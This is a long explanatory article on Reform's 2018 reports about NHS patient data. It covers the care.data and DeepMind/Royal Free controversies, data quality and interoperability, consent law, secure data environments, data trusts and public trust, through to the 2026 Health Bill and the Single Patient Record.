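# Reform's work on NHS data, data sharing and public trust

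## Reform, its NHS data reports and the controversies behind them

Reform, a London think tank that renamed itself Re:State in May 2025, studies British public services and proposes changes to them. In 2018 it published four reports on public data. Three dealt with the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system through which most people in the UK get their health care: *Thinking on its own*, on artificial intelligence; Borrows's *A data-driven approach to personalised cancer care* (2018); and *Making NHS data work for everyone*, on companies that use patient records. The fourth, Timmis, Heselwood and Harwich's *Sharing the benefits* (2018), covered the whole public sector.

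Reform's reports on NHS data followed two public rows over patient records. NHS England, the body then running the health service in England, had given up care.data, a national scheme to gather family doctors' records. The data protection regulator had also found that a London hospital trust broke the law when it passed 1.6 million patients' records to the AI company DeepMind.

### A charity with corporate sponsors

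Andrew Haldenby and Nick Herbert, later a Conservative MP, founded Reform in 2001. They incorporated it that December as a company called Reform Britain, and in May 2004 registered a charity, the Reform Research Trust. The fullest account of its early years and sponsors is Powerbase's *Reform*, an entry in a wiki that is openly critical of Reform. Powerbase calls Reform a free-market think tank, and Reform's older health papers are consistent with that description. One from March 2014 proposed a £10-a-month NHS membership charge. Reform describes itself as independent and "strictly non-party", and its advisory board in 2017 included the Labour MP Frank Field and a former Labour health minister, Lord Warner.

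Reform's name began to cause problems when Nigel Farage's Brexit Party sought to call itself Reform UK. The charity objected in November 2020, but the Electoral Commission approved the party's new name two months later. Members of the public then wrote to the think tank offering to stand in elections, asking to join and chasing up donations, as Markson (2025) reported in *Ex-cab sec and politicians share ideas to reform the state*. The think tank renamed itself Re:State on 19 May 2025 to "end the confusion". The two organisations have no connection, but readers looking up the think tank's older work can still confuse them. One online library credits the report by Timmis and colleagues to "Reform UK", a name the party did not take until 2021.

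Companies sponsor Reform, mainly by paying towards its events. Individuals also donate, and it competes for some grants. In October 2017, three months before the first of the NHS data reports, its corporate partners included the drug company Pfizer, the medical-device maker BD, the health-services company Optum, BT, HP, KPMG, Deloitte and Accenture. Baxter Healthcare, Alliance Medical, Cisco and McKinsey were among the organisations that gave more than £5,000 in 2016. Who Funds You?, a project that grades think tanks on funding transparency, gave Reform a B in November 2022 for naming at least 85 per cent of its larger donors.

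Powerbase objects that such sponsors stand to gain from the advice. It points to health insurers and a private hospital group that paid Reform while Reform argued for patient charges and a bigger role for insurers. The same concern applies to data, since several of the 2017 partners sell technology or consultancy to public bodies and a drug company has obvious uses for patient records. Reform replies that it keeps editorial control of everything it writes and sends most of its research to outside reviewers. It also prints a notice that a report "may not represent the views of our donors and partners". According to Powerbase, Reform has gone further, stating that neither companies nor individuals fund any of its research.

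That last assurance is hard to reconcile with the cancer paper, in which Borrows thanks AbbVie, an American drug company, "for kindly supporting this paper". She also interviewed two of its representatives. Perhaps Reform's policy had changed since then, or perhaps it did not count "support" as funding. The paper's four "external reviewers" included Reform's own director of research, Eleonora Harwich, and a consultant whom Borrows had also interviewed; the other two stayed anonymous. This was much weaker than review at an academic journal. None of this shows that AbbVie shaped the conclusions, however, and a director of Cancer Research UK sat on the paper's two-person advisory board. Also in Reform's favour, *Making NHS data work for everyone* urged the government to hire legal and business experts to help the NHS bargain with companies, which is not obviously something a corporate sponsor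 would want.

### What the NHS records, and for whom

Patient records build up as a by-product of treatment. Every visit to a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor), hospital stay or blood test adds to them, as Sudlow describes in *Uniting the UK's Health Data*, an independent review. Williams (2023) described how this worked at the Royal Free hospitals in London in *Prismall v Google UK*, a High Court judgment. The computer system generated a coded message at each event in a patient's stay, such as admission, an X-ray order, the result or discharge. A message could carry the patient's name, date of birth, address and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's free-text notes. Separately, clinical coders read the doctors' handwritten notes and turned diagnoses and procedures into codes.

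National data collections are uneven. Borrows found that hospital consultants had to submit closely related details about a single cancer patient to four different registries. Yet most laboratory tests and scans have no national data system, according to HDR UK's *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system*, a summary of Sudlow's findings.

Who may see a patient's record depends on the purpose. The General Medical Council defines direct care as "activities that directly contribute to the diagnosis, care and treatment of an individual", together with the administrative work that supports them. A nurse who checks a patient's allergies before giving a drug is providing direct care. Any other use is a secondary use, such as medical research, planning how many beds a region needs, or building a product. For direct care, staff can usually rely on implied consent instead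 of asking, because a patient who comes for treatment would expect the people treating them to read the notes. Secondary use needs some other justification, such as explicit consent.

Machine learning depends heavily on secondary use. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples rather than having a programmer write them. It needs a great many examples, and *Thinking on its own* stresses that errors and gaps in the records make its results less accurate. To learn which patients are likely to deteriorate, a system needs the histories of thousands of earlier patients, including their outcomes. This use is secondary because it does nothing for the earlier patients' own treatment. Cross noted in *Reform report highlights need for 'fair exchange' in use of healthcare data* that records made for care may lack the items a researcher wants, and that the NHS has long struggled to join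 up one person's records.

### care.data

NHS England developed care.data from 2013, according to *care data scrapped after review of security standards* (2016) by the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS. *Government scraps flagship GP record-sharing project care.data*, in the GPs' magazine Pulse, describes a plan to extract patient information from GP records, link it with hospital records and share the linked data more widely. Patients could opt out of having their confidential GP data shared for purposes beyond direct care.

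On 18 February 2014, days before the scheme was due to go live, NHS England stopped it after complaints from GPs, their professional organisations and the patients' watchdog Healthwatch. In *NHS England acts in response to concerns about information sharing*, Tim Kelsey (2014), NHS England's national director for patients and information, defended the programme but conceded that patients needed more time to learn about the sharing of their information, its benefits "and their right to object". NHS England planned to try again in four regions, but in January 2015 its *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) confirmed that NHS England had not yet collected any patient data from GPs and that the opt-out was not yet working.

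On the morning of 6 July 2016, Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the government on the confidentiality of health records, published a review of data security and consent. By that afternoon the government had announced the closure of care.data, according to Digital Health's *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016). George Freeman, the life sciences minister, said the government was still "absolutely committed" to sharing information and passed the work to another board. Reform's authors later called the episode "a clear moment where public opinion overturned policy".

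### DeepMind and the Royal Free

By then a second dispute was under way. Researchers at University College London had been building a system to detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among emergency patients and often goes unnoticed. The project ended in 2015, and the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, with the university, asked DeepMind, a Google company, to produce a replacement. The two sides signed an information-sharing agreement on or about 29 September 2015. The next month the Royal Free redirected a live feed of patient messages to DeepMind and sent a one-off batch of historical records. The agreement allowed for five years of history, but DeepMind received at most four because much of the older data was of poor quality or in the wrong format. The records covered about 1.6 million people. Neither side in the later litigation disputed that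 these people were not asked or told about the transfer, or given a chance to opt out.

The product was Streams, an app on dedicated iPhones carried by certain Royal Free clinicians. It tracked creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, in patients' test results and sent an alert when a change suggested kidney injury. It also showed the patient's history on the same screen, so doctors no longer had to search several systems for it. Streams went live in February 2017.

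The alerts ran on a fixed NHS decision tree and used no AI, although people often remember this as an AI scandal. But the suspicion that DeepMind wanted more had some basis. The 2015 agreement also covered real-time diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and that October the company applied for ethical approval to study whether machine learning could predict kidney injury better. A January 2016 memorandum referred to a "wide-ranging collaborative relationship". DeepMind says it never pursued the wider project and used Royal Free patients' data only for Streams. The patients' lawyers could not contradict this, but they pointed out that the company had said little about when and why it changed course.

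The Royal Free argued that it did not legally need to ask patients for consent, because clinicians would use Streams for direct care and consent was therefore implied. The National Data Guardian questioned this in a letter to the Information Commissioner in October 2016, because the trust had also told her that the app was not yet in use and was only going through small-scale tests. In December she told the Royal Free that implied consent is valid only where the use of data matches what people reasonably expect, and that this use did not.

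The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, agreed. On 3 July 2017 it ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. It did not accept that testing an app was direct care, and it found breaches of four of the Act's eight principles, including fair and lawful processing. Elizabeth Denham, the Commissioner, said in the ICO's *Royal Free* announcement (2017) that the trust "could and should have been far more transparent". She imposed no fine but asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. The finding was against the Royal Free alone because the trust was the data controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used, while DeepMind processed the data on its instructions. DeepMind still apologised. In *The Information Commissioner,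 the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote "We got that wrong, and we need to do better", admitting that the company had built for doctors and nurses and neglected patients and the public.

Two disputes continued after the ruling. DeepMind maintains that the ICO misunderstood the tests, saying that all 1.6 million records were loaded into the system but clinicians opened those of only 200 to 300 kidney patients. Williams left that dispute unresolved. The second was over the audit by the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in May 2018 that the Royal Free had not breached its duty of confidence. Caldicott rejected its reasoning in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* (2019). Linklaters had judged confidentiality by the clinician's conscience, but she thought the test should be what the patient would expect. Her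 view seems better, since a well-meaning doctor could in good conscience justify nearly any transfer. The ICO closed the case in July 2019 with no outstanding concerns.

Andrew Prismall, who had been treated at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, but the courts awarded them nothing. English law allows such a claim only if everyone represented has "the same interest", so his lawyers asked for the minimum that every member of the class could claim, whatever their circumstances. That minimum could be close to zero, because a single unremarkable hospital visit might reveal almost nothing private. Williams struck out the claim in May 2023 because not every member had a realistic prospect of winning more than trivial damages. On 11 December 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited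 and another* (2024). The judges said such a claim "is always going to be very difficult to bring", in a passage quoted by Prismall's own barristers, Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024). Neither court held that the transfer had been lawful. The Royal Free stopped using Streams for kidney alerts around November 2019 and had dropped it entirely by January 2023.

The Royal Free and care.data episodes were different failures, though writers on NHS data tend to mention them together. The Commissioner found a breach of data protection law at the Royal Free, over an app that reached the wards. The care.data scheme failed through lack of trust before it had properly begun. A sound legal basis and some openness might have prevented the Royal Free's problems, but legal compliance alone probably would not have saved care.data.

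### The reports

| Report | Date | Authors | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking on its own* | January 2018 | Eleonora Harwich, Kate Laycock | What could AI do for the NHS, and what stands in the way? | 35 interviews |
| *Sharing the benefits* | 2018 | Sarah Timmis, Luke Heselwood, Eleonora Harwich | How can public bodies share and use personal data better? | About 30 interviews |
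| *A data-driven approach to personalised cancer care* | October 2018 | Maisie Borrows | How could better data improve cancer care at each stage? | At least 12 interviewees; a map of cancer datasets |
| *Making NHS data work for everyone* | December 2018 | Eleonora Harwich, Rose Lasko-Skinner | On what terms should companies use NHS data? | A catalogue of NHS partnerships with companies |

Some references date the last of these to 2019, probably because a government news site reposted Reform's summary that January. But PharmaTimes' *NHS risks losing revenue without data strategy* (2018) covered it on 11 December 2018, and Fiore (2018) did so two days later in *NHS needs national strategy on data sharing deals, report says*. The publication month of *Sharing the benefits* is less certain. Timmis (2018) wrote on the same subject in *Rebooting trust in the government's data drive* on 16 August,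 which suggests it was published that summer.

Harwich co-wrote three of the four reports and reviewed the other, so the programme reflects one person's thinking more than the list of names suggests. In a set of slides, *Data sharing in the public sector*, Harwich described eight to nine months' work on *Sharing the benefits*, with an advisory board and three external reviewers. The programme also relies on interviews. Talking to thirty-odd clinicians, officials and company people is a good way to learn what obstacles they face, but it cannot measure how common each obstacle is or what removing it would be worth. People who agree to discuss NHS data with a think tank are also more likely than most to want more done with it.

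Reform's later paper *Data-driven healthcare* dealt with regulation and regulators. The AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, dates it to August 2026, probably by mistake, since Reform had given up that name more than a year earlier. Another paper, on using health data to improve the health of whole populations, grew out of a roundtable with Tim Ferris of NHS England. OneLondon's *How do we make talking about health and care data as easy* compared health data with banking: people now check their finances on their phones without much thought, but still worry about joining up their health records.

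## Making records accurate, digital and linked

Many people handle a patient's record before an algorithm can learn from it, from the nurse or doctor who makes the entry to the analyst who extracts it and links it to other records. Harwich and Laycock found in *Thinking on its own* that the NHS lost or distorted information throughout this process.

### From the ward to the algorithm

In 2018 many hospitals still kept some of their notes on paper, which algorithms cannot use until someone types them up. Scanned notes are also hard to use, because a computer stores each page as a picture and cannot readily pick out details such as a blood pressure reading. The report's Recommendation 3 was that the NHS should finish digitising its data and produce all new data in machine-readable form, which software can process directly, such as a number in a labelled field.

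Staff can still fill those fields badly. A nurse with a slow, awkward system may leave the entry until the end of the shift, or put everything in a free-text box. Most errors start when data is entered, and later cleaning cannot recover what a nurse never recorded. Reform therefore recommended that the NHS consider how easy a system is to use before buying it (Recommendation 4). Eight years on, hospitals rely much less on paper, but awkward software is still a problem. NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* describes "strong digital foundations" but also reports that many clinicians spend significant time on administrative tasks in their electronic records. In its *RCP view on digital and AI*, the Royal College of Physicians was still asking the government in January 2026 to invest in IT "that work[s]" and in better data and electronic records.

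Late entry matters most for algorithms that give warnings. If a nurse measures a falling blood pressure at 2 pm and types it in at 6 pm, a system that monitors for deterioration receives the reading four hours late. Gaps cause a different problem because they are seldom random. Doctors order a test when something worries them, so a missing result often means that the patient looked well. A developer who discards every incomplete record may therefore train the algorithm mostly on sicker people.

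Coding causes subtler errors because several codes may fit the same patient. Someone with rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints, might have a code for the disease, for a positive blood test, or just for inflamed joints. Anyone counting cases must decide which codes to accept. In an example from *Thinking on its own*, that choice changed the estimated incidence of the disease (new cases in a given period) nearly sevenfold.

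As an invented example, suppose a group of GP practices has 100,000 patients. A researcher who accepts only the most specific codes finds 20 new cases in a year. A colleague who also accepts the vaguer codes finds 136 in the same records, 6.8 times as many. An algorithm trained on the strict list would treat the other 116 people as free of the disease, although some of them have it. One trained on the broad list would treat some people who only had sore joints as having it. Collecting more records would not help, because the new ones would be just as ambiguous. Someone has to check a sample of the codes against the full notes or a specialist's diagnosis.

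The last concern in the report was that some groups appear too rarely in the data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9,500 of 10,000 test records come from one ethnic group and 500 from another, and that an algorithm is right for 95 per cent of the first group but only 70 per cent of the second. Its overall accuracy is still almost 94 per cent, so a developer who publishes only that figure hides the lower accuracy for the second group. Daniel Ray, data director of NHS Digital, the body that then ran the health service's national data collections, raised much the same concern in a reply to Reform, asking whether an algorithm that works in one group of patients would also work in another (NHS Digital, 2018).

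### The Data Quality Maturity Index

The NHS already had a way of measuring some of these faults. NHS Digital first published its Data Quality Maturity Index in May 2016 and updated it every quarter. The index scores data from hospitals and other providers on completeness (how often they fill in an item) and validity (how often the entry is one the rules allow). It began with core items including the NHS number, date of birth, gender, postcode, clinical speciality and consultant. If a hospital sent 1,000 records, filled in the postcode on 950 and gave a genuine postcode on 931 of those, its postcodes would be 95 per cent complete and 98 per cent valid.

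Reform objected that providers could choose whether to submit. Voluntary measures of quality tend to attract organisations that expect to do well, so the national results leave out the worst data and overstate quality. Recommendation 5 was to make submission mandatory.

In NHS Digital's reply of 12 January 2018, Ray agreed that "we need to get the data right" and said NHS Digital was "encouraging partners" to use the index, but did not address the call for compulsion. NHS England absorbed NHS Digital in 2023, and the Health Bill now before Parliament would abolish NHS England. According to the government's *Health Bill data and digital functions fact sheet*, the power to require data from health and care bodies would then pass to the health secretary. Ministers could use that power to demand data for monitoring quality, but this is not the same as adopting Reform's proposal for the index.

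Compulsion would have fixed only part of the problem. A patient's old postcode would still count as complete and valid three years after they had moved. None of the core items that NHS Digital named was a diagnosis, so a hospital could have scored perfectly on all of them even if its arthritis codes were full of errors. The index was better suited to checking whether a hospital could identify its patients than whether it had recorded their illnesses correctly, though NHS Digital did plan to add more items and datasets.

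### Getting systems to exchange records

Good records are of limited use if they cannot be shared with other systems. Interoperability, the ability of different IT systems to exchange records and use them without special effort, requires a connection between the systems and an agreed format for the records.

Systems can connect through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program accepts from another. An API lets a GP's software retrieve a patient's latest blood results from a hospital's system without anyone logging in to both. The NHS has increasingly used a standard format for this data called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire"), from the international body HL7. FHIR divides a record into standard units called resources. A kidney test result, for example, becomes an "Observation" with labelled fields for the type of test,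 value, unit, time and patient. Any system that follows the standard can find the value without programmers writing a translation for each pair of systems.

FHIR is an open standard, so anyone may read the specification and build software to it. A hospital whose supplier instead stores records in a proprietary format may find it too expensive to switch, and the supplier has little reason to make switching easier. Recommendation 6 of *Thinking on its own* was to require all health IT suppliers to build in interoperability from the start, so that staff could move data from one system to another. It followed a 2016 review of NHS technology by Robert Wachter, an American doctor. But a shared format does not ensure that hospitals use codes in the same way. If two hospitals code arthritis differently, their records will still be inconsistent even when they share data through FHIR.

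Recommendation 7 was that NHS Digital should commission a review of how the health service could use data from wearable devices and sensors. A watch that records someone's heart rate all day provides data between appointments, but people who buy such watches are not representative of patients, so the data could make the under-representation of some groups worse.

*Sharing the benefits* extended the argument to the whole public sector. Timmis and colleagues pointed out that the Metropolitan Police used 750 different systems, many of them incompatible, and that departments recorded even names and dates in different ways. They recommended APIs and, in time, mandatory open standards for every new public sector IT system. They also proposed a quality kitemark for accurate and well-maintained datasets, and said every public body should qualify for it. The kitemark has the same weakness as the index,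 because its value would depend on what the assessors checked. If they looked only for blank fields, a department could earn it with complete but inaccurate data.

The report proposed that the Cabinet Office lead on data sharing instead of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which had less influence over other departments. It also proposed specific data-sharing duties for the government's new Chief Data Officer and Data Advisory Board, and suggested using local agreements as pilots for larger ones. Responsibility for the government's own use of data moved to the Cabinet Office in 2020, then to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024. Changing the department in charge every few years makes it difficult to achieve leadership that "looks beyond the political cycle", as the report put it. The proposal on standards has made more progress. The Data (Use and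 Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set binding information standards for companies that supply IT to health and social care, which is close to what both reports proposed.

Borrows's cancer paper shows why linking matters even when every dataset is sound. The GP records the first symptoms, the laboratory holds the biopsy results, and other databases cover scans, chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Linking means matching the entries that belong to one person, usually by NHS number. An analyst can then check whether patients who saw their GP several times before a referral were diagnosed later, or compare how people with similar tumours fared on different drugs. Both analyses need more than one dataset, and the second is central to the personalised treatment in the paper's title.

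Her finding that consultants sent overlapping details about one patient to four registries also concerns data quality. Typing the same facts four times wastes a consultant's time and creates four chances of a mistake, and when the copies disagree, an analyst may be unable to tell which is right. Linking records also introduces errors. One wrong digit in an NHS number can split a patient's history in two or attach it to another patient, which is a good reason for the index to check something so basic.

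### The Somerset and Leicester figures

Reform's *Sharing the benefits* supported the case for data sharing with two local examples. It said that sharing data between GPs and hospitals to spot at-risk patients early had "helped to reduce admissions in Somerset by 30 per cent". It also credited data sharing with an 80 per cent fall in mental health detentions in Leicester.

The report's online summary gives no source for the Somerset figure and omits the number of patients, the dates and the kind of admission. The phrase "helped to" also leaves unclear how much of the fall came from data. A 30 per cent fall among a few hundred frail patients would be much easier to believe than one across all of a county's admissions, but also much less important.

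Even a correct figure might mislead, because schemes like this choose people who have recently been very ill. If 1,000 patients had two admissions each last year, some because of a fall or a bad winter infection that was unlikely to recur, the group would probably have fewer admissions this year even without the scheme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A drop from 2,000 admissions to 1,400 would be a 30 per cent reduction, but the scheme might have caused little of it. Researchers usually address this by following similar patients in a place without the scheme, and Reform offered no such comparison.

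Something other than access to records may also have contributed to the fall in detentions in Leicester. Several English police forces in those years ran "street triage" schemes, in which a mental health nurse goes out with officers and can look up a distressed person's records. If the Leicester figure comes from such a scheme, the nurse may have prevented detentions by talking to the person and knowing which clinic was open. The records probably helped, but a before-and-after figure cannot separate their effect from the nurse's. The size of the fall is also hard to judge without the number of detentions at the start.

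So Reform did not show that data sharing caused either fall. The claims may still be partly true, since seeing a patient's history clearly helps a doctor. But they are anecdotes, which are a poor basis for estimating what linking the whole NHS would save.

### Sudlow's barriers and the Single Patient Record

When Sudlow published her review in November 2024, the NHS held far more digital data than in 2018, and much of the difficulty had shifted from recording data to getting access to it. She described a lack of national systems for most tests and scans, and researchers waiting months or years while separate organisations made overlapping checks on access to the data each was responsible for. She urged the government to treat health data as critical national infrastructure and to set up a national service for accessing it. Ministers have taken up the idea of a national service as the Health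 Data Research Service.

For patients' own treatment, the government's answer is the Single Patient Record, which would bring together health and social care information on everyone in England. Staff in many areas already use shared care records, but each covers only one region. The national Summary Care Record holds little beyond essentials such as medicines and allergies, as the law firm Hill Dickinson explains in *The Single Patient Record*. In its fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026), the government cites a review of 611 women who died during pregnancy or in the following year. Fragmented care and poor communication, which often kept critical information from the people treating the women, were a significant factor in nearly half of the deaths. This evidence is more persuasive than the Somerset figure because the reviewers examined individual cases, although we cannot tell from it how many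 of the women a shared record would have saved.

The Health Bill would let the health secretary make regulations on who must supply data to the record, who may see them and how to enforce the rules, but it would not create the record itself. A GP practice or hospital that refused to supply data could face a fine. Hill Dickinson says the regulations could set aside the usual duty of confidentiality for data in the record, but ministers would first have to consult and win the approval of both Houses of Parliament. IT suppliers may also have duties. A government document quoted by Pulse describes requiring them to process data for the record and to update other clinical systems when the record changes. That goes further than Reform's Recommendation 6, which concerned how suppliers built their systems.

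The government's timetable is ambitious:

| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Clinicians have better access to the records of at least 80 per cent of patients, through links between existing shared care records |
| 2028 | All patients can see a core set of their data in the NHS App |
| 2030 | The whole population has access to the full range of data |

Maternity and frailty come first, followed by other services including cancer and mental health. Patients should be able to ask for corrections and, "over time", add their own information, which might eventually include the wearable data in Recommendation 7.

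MPs debated the Bill at second reading on 1 June 2026 and finished considering it in early September. It reached the House of Lords on 9 September, and peers were still considering amendments in committee in late November, according to the papers listed in UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). On 1 December, PoliticsHome's opinion article *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) called for the Bill to include open standards, patient rights and usable data.

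The fiercest opposition comes from medConfidential, which campaigns for medical confidentiality. Ali's *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026) explains that each GP practice is currently the data controller for its patients' records, so its partners decide how to share them. Under the Bill, "politicians in London will make decisions" about the use of data in GP practices, Sam Smith of medConfidential told the GPs' magazine Pulse (*GP leaders warn Health Bill gives ministers sweeping powers over patient data*). The group's *Second Reading of the Health Bill* complains that patients would have no legal control over the sharing. medConfidential wants a statutory opt-out, and the amendments it proposes in *Health Bill* (2026) would define the record as existing for patient care.

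On accuracy, Smith also said that hospitals and other providers would write into what had been the GP's own notes, so the GP would no longer know who had vouched for each entry. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, likewise asked who would be liable for another provider's mistake. Linking records does not correct a wrong diagnosis, and many more doctors would see it in a national record.

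The government answers that it is not building one giant database. Phil Koczan, a GP who advises NHS England, wrote in Pulse that the intention is to connect GP and hospital systems, not to replace them. He added that only people directly involved in a patient's care would see the information they need, and that there would be a record of who had looked. The government's fact sheet *Health Bill* says the Bill creates no new legal route to the record for planning or research, so anyone wanting it for those purposes would need a legal basis that already exists elsewhere.

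Some of the criticism goes too far. Pulse reported that the health secretary could disclose information from the record for research, or as a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The clause it printed refers to "an information system" and does not name the Single Patient Record, so it may not apply as the article suggests. The magazine also quoted Smith as saying that the record would run on the NHS's existing Federated Data Platform, but the government says it will use several suppliers and has not chosen them.

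However, medConfidential has the stronger argument on control. A minister could set the rules for records even if they never leave a GP's computer. Parliament can approve or reject regulations of this kind but normally cannot amend them. An MP asked the government who would be the data controller and who would be liable for misuse. The junior health minister Preet Kaur Gill replied on 8 June that ministers had not yet decided how to deliver the record, in an answer republished as Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2026). Pulse had already reported that control would probably go to NHS England, which the same Bill would abolish.

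## Consent, data trusts and public confidence

Whoever controls the Single Patient Record will have to decide who else may use its data, and whether patients must agree first. In *Thinking on its own*, Harwich and Laycock approached that problem by sorting patient data into three kinds, according to how easily someone could identify the patient.

### Three kinds of data

| Kind of data | Example | Consent needed, in Reform's scheme | Complication in law |
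|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | A scan with the patient's name and NHS number | Implied for direct care, explicit for other uses | Some secondary uses can go ahead without consent |
| De-personalised | The same scan with a code in place of the name | None, but with safeguards | Data protection law usually still applies |
| Anonymous | The number of scans a hospital did last year | None | Few detailed records are truly anonymous |

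The scheme is a reasonable guide for a developer, but it makes consent look more important than it is in law. Under the duty of confidentiality, which judges developed case by case, a doctor may not pass on what a patient has told them without the patient's agreement or some other justification. Under data protection law, which applies separately, NHS bodies usually rely on their public duties instead of consent.

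Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 is the main way to set aside the duty of confidentiality. It lets researchers and planners apply to use identifiable records without patients' consent. For example, a team might want to match the records of 200,000 people who had cancer 20 years ago with death certificates. Many would have died or moved, and those who replied to a letter would probably be healthier than the rest, so requiring consent would make the results unreliable. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, a panel at the Health Research Authority, advises whether such a use is in the public interest and whether the team could instead get consent or work without identifiers.

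Since 25 May 2018, four months after *Thinking on its own* came out, patients in England have also had a national data opt-out. It stops their confidential information from being used for research and planning, except where there is a court order, a legal requirement or an overriding public interest. Officials told a public panel that it covers only identifiable data, and that whether it applies to pseudonymised data depends on the Information Commissioner's guidance, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026). An older "Type 1" opt-out, which patients register with their GP, stops identifiable data from leaving the practice for anything except care. In March 2025, 5.6 per cent of patients (3.46 million people) had the national opt-out and 3.3 per cent had the Type 1 opt-out, according to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time*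 (2026).

### Law or culture

Harwich and Laycock thought that culture blocked data sharing in the NHS more than the law did. The Academy of Medical Sciences had made a similar complaint in 2006, saying that NHS bodies were so wary of legal risk that they insisted on consent or anonymised data even where the law required neither (cited in Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015, *The social licence for research*). Their caution is easy to understand, because a manager who wrongly shares data can face censure, as the Royal Free did, but rarely hears about the research that a refusal prevented.

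*Sharing the benefits* put more of the blame on the law. Before sharing data, a public body must find a legal "gateway", a power to pass on information for a given purpose, and the report said this "can take years". The two explanations are compatible, since a nervous official has more reason to stall when the rules are hard to follow. But a change of attitude won't be enough if finding a gateway really takes years.

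Reform mostly proposed better advice. *Thinking on its own* called for an interactive guide to the rules, such as a chatbot, and *Sharing the benefits* called for the Information Commissioner's Office to work with specialist organisations that could advise public bodies. Four health regulators opened an online advice service for AI developers in 2023, similar to the first idea. A guide can clear up confusion, but the person who has to sign still bears the legal risk. The government has since gone further, promising in July 2025 to reform the regulations behind section 251 approvals, and to overhaul access to NHS research data by the end of 2026. Understanding Patient Data, a project that explains the use of health data to the public, lists both among current policy debates.

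### Training data and secure environments

*Thinking on its own* also asked NHS Digital to list datasets suitable for training AI, such as collections of medical images, and to make them easier for companies to obtain. The Goldacre Review, published in 2022, gives good reason to be careful about how companies get this data. Ben Goldacre, the doctor and researcher who led the review for the government, argued that removing names from records protects patients poorly, because the events in a detailed record can be enough to identify someone.

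An example with invented round numbers shows how someone could find a colleague in a file of 60 million de-personalised records. Knowing that she is a woman born in 1980 narrows the search to about 375,000 records. If a tenth of those women had a baby in 2012, about 720 of them gave birth in any one week, and perhaps seven of those live in the right town. If only one of the seven broke her wrist in 2019, as the colleague did, that record is hers, and it will also show any abortion, depression or sexually transmitted infection.

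Goldacre recommended that the NHS stop sending out copies of patient data and instead have researchers work in what he called trusted research environments, which the NHS now calls secure data environments. Approved researchers log in to a controlled system, run their analysis there and take away only the results, after staff have checked that these identify nobody. Goldacre's own team runs a strict version, OpenSAFELY, in which researchers write their code on dummy data and the system runs it on real records that they never see. This gave him some stake in the model he recommended, but the argument about re-identification still holds.

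Companies could still train algorithms this way, so Reform's proposal remains possible in a modified form. AI makes the final check before release harder. Staff can read a table of results, but a trained model consists of millions of numbers, and models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data.

Keeping data secure also doesn't make every use of it legitimate. Researchers trained Foresight, an AI model that predicts health outcomes, on 57 million patients' records inside NHS England's secure environment. NHS England paused the work in 2025 after GPs' leaders objected that the GP data had been collected for Covid-19 research. medConfidential (2026) makes a similar complaint about the reuse of pandemic data, and argues that people must be able to believe the promises made in the next pandemic.

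### What happened to data trusts

A hospital that wants to share data with a company normally has to negotiate its own agreement. Data trusts were meant to avoid this. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti proposed them in October 2017, in a review of the AI industry for the government. Their data trust was a set of standard terms and procedures that organisations could reuse, not a trust in the legal sense. Reform hoped that such frameworks would let the NHS share data with AI developers safely and fairly, but complained that the trusts' remit was unclear.

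The complaint was justified. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that ran the first pilots with the government, defined a data trust in 2019 as a legal structure for independent stewardship of data. Some academics wanted trustees to have a legal duty to the people described in the data, which is very different from a template for organisations that want to make deals. The 2019 pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and a London borough's data. A later project examined whether patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records might share them through a trust, but data trusts never became a normal route to NHS data. The health service invested in secure data environments instead.

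### Reform's figures and remedies

Reform also worried about public distrust. *Thinking on its own* cited a survey in which 41 per cent of people trusted their GP surgery with their data and 35 per cent trusted the wider NHS. In August 2018 Timmis added that "just 9%" felt the government had their best interests at heart when sharing data, and that 15 per cent were confident government organisations would deal well with a cyber-attack. She did not say who ran the survey, when, or what the exact questions were.

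Such details matter because the wording of a question can change the answers considerably. Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026), published in July, cites a 2023 survey by the Health Foundation, a charity, in which 69 per cent of 7,100 people trusted their GP practice with their data. That is 28 points higher than when Reform wrote, but the difference is not good evidence that trust rose by that much. In 2024, 83 per cent told NHS England that they trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure, but in May 2026 only 52 per cent told Understanding Patient Data they were confident that it had strong protections. The second poll let people answer "unsure", and 27 per cent did. About a fifth gave a negative answer in each poll. The surveys agree much more closely on the ranking of organisations, with GPs well above national government, which 34 per cent trusted in the 2023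 survey.

Timmis proposed two remedies. The first was to explain better how public bodies use data, and she cited Understanding Patient Data, which the Wellcome Trust had set up, as a model. The second was an audit trail of who used each record and when, perhaps kept on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared log in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so altering an old entry leaves evidence.

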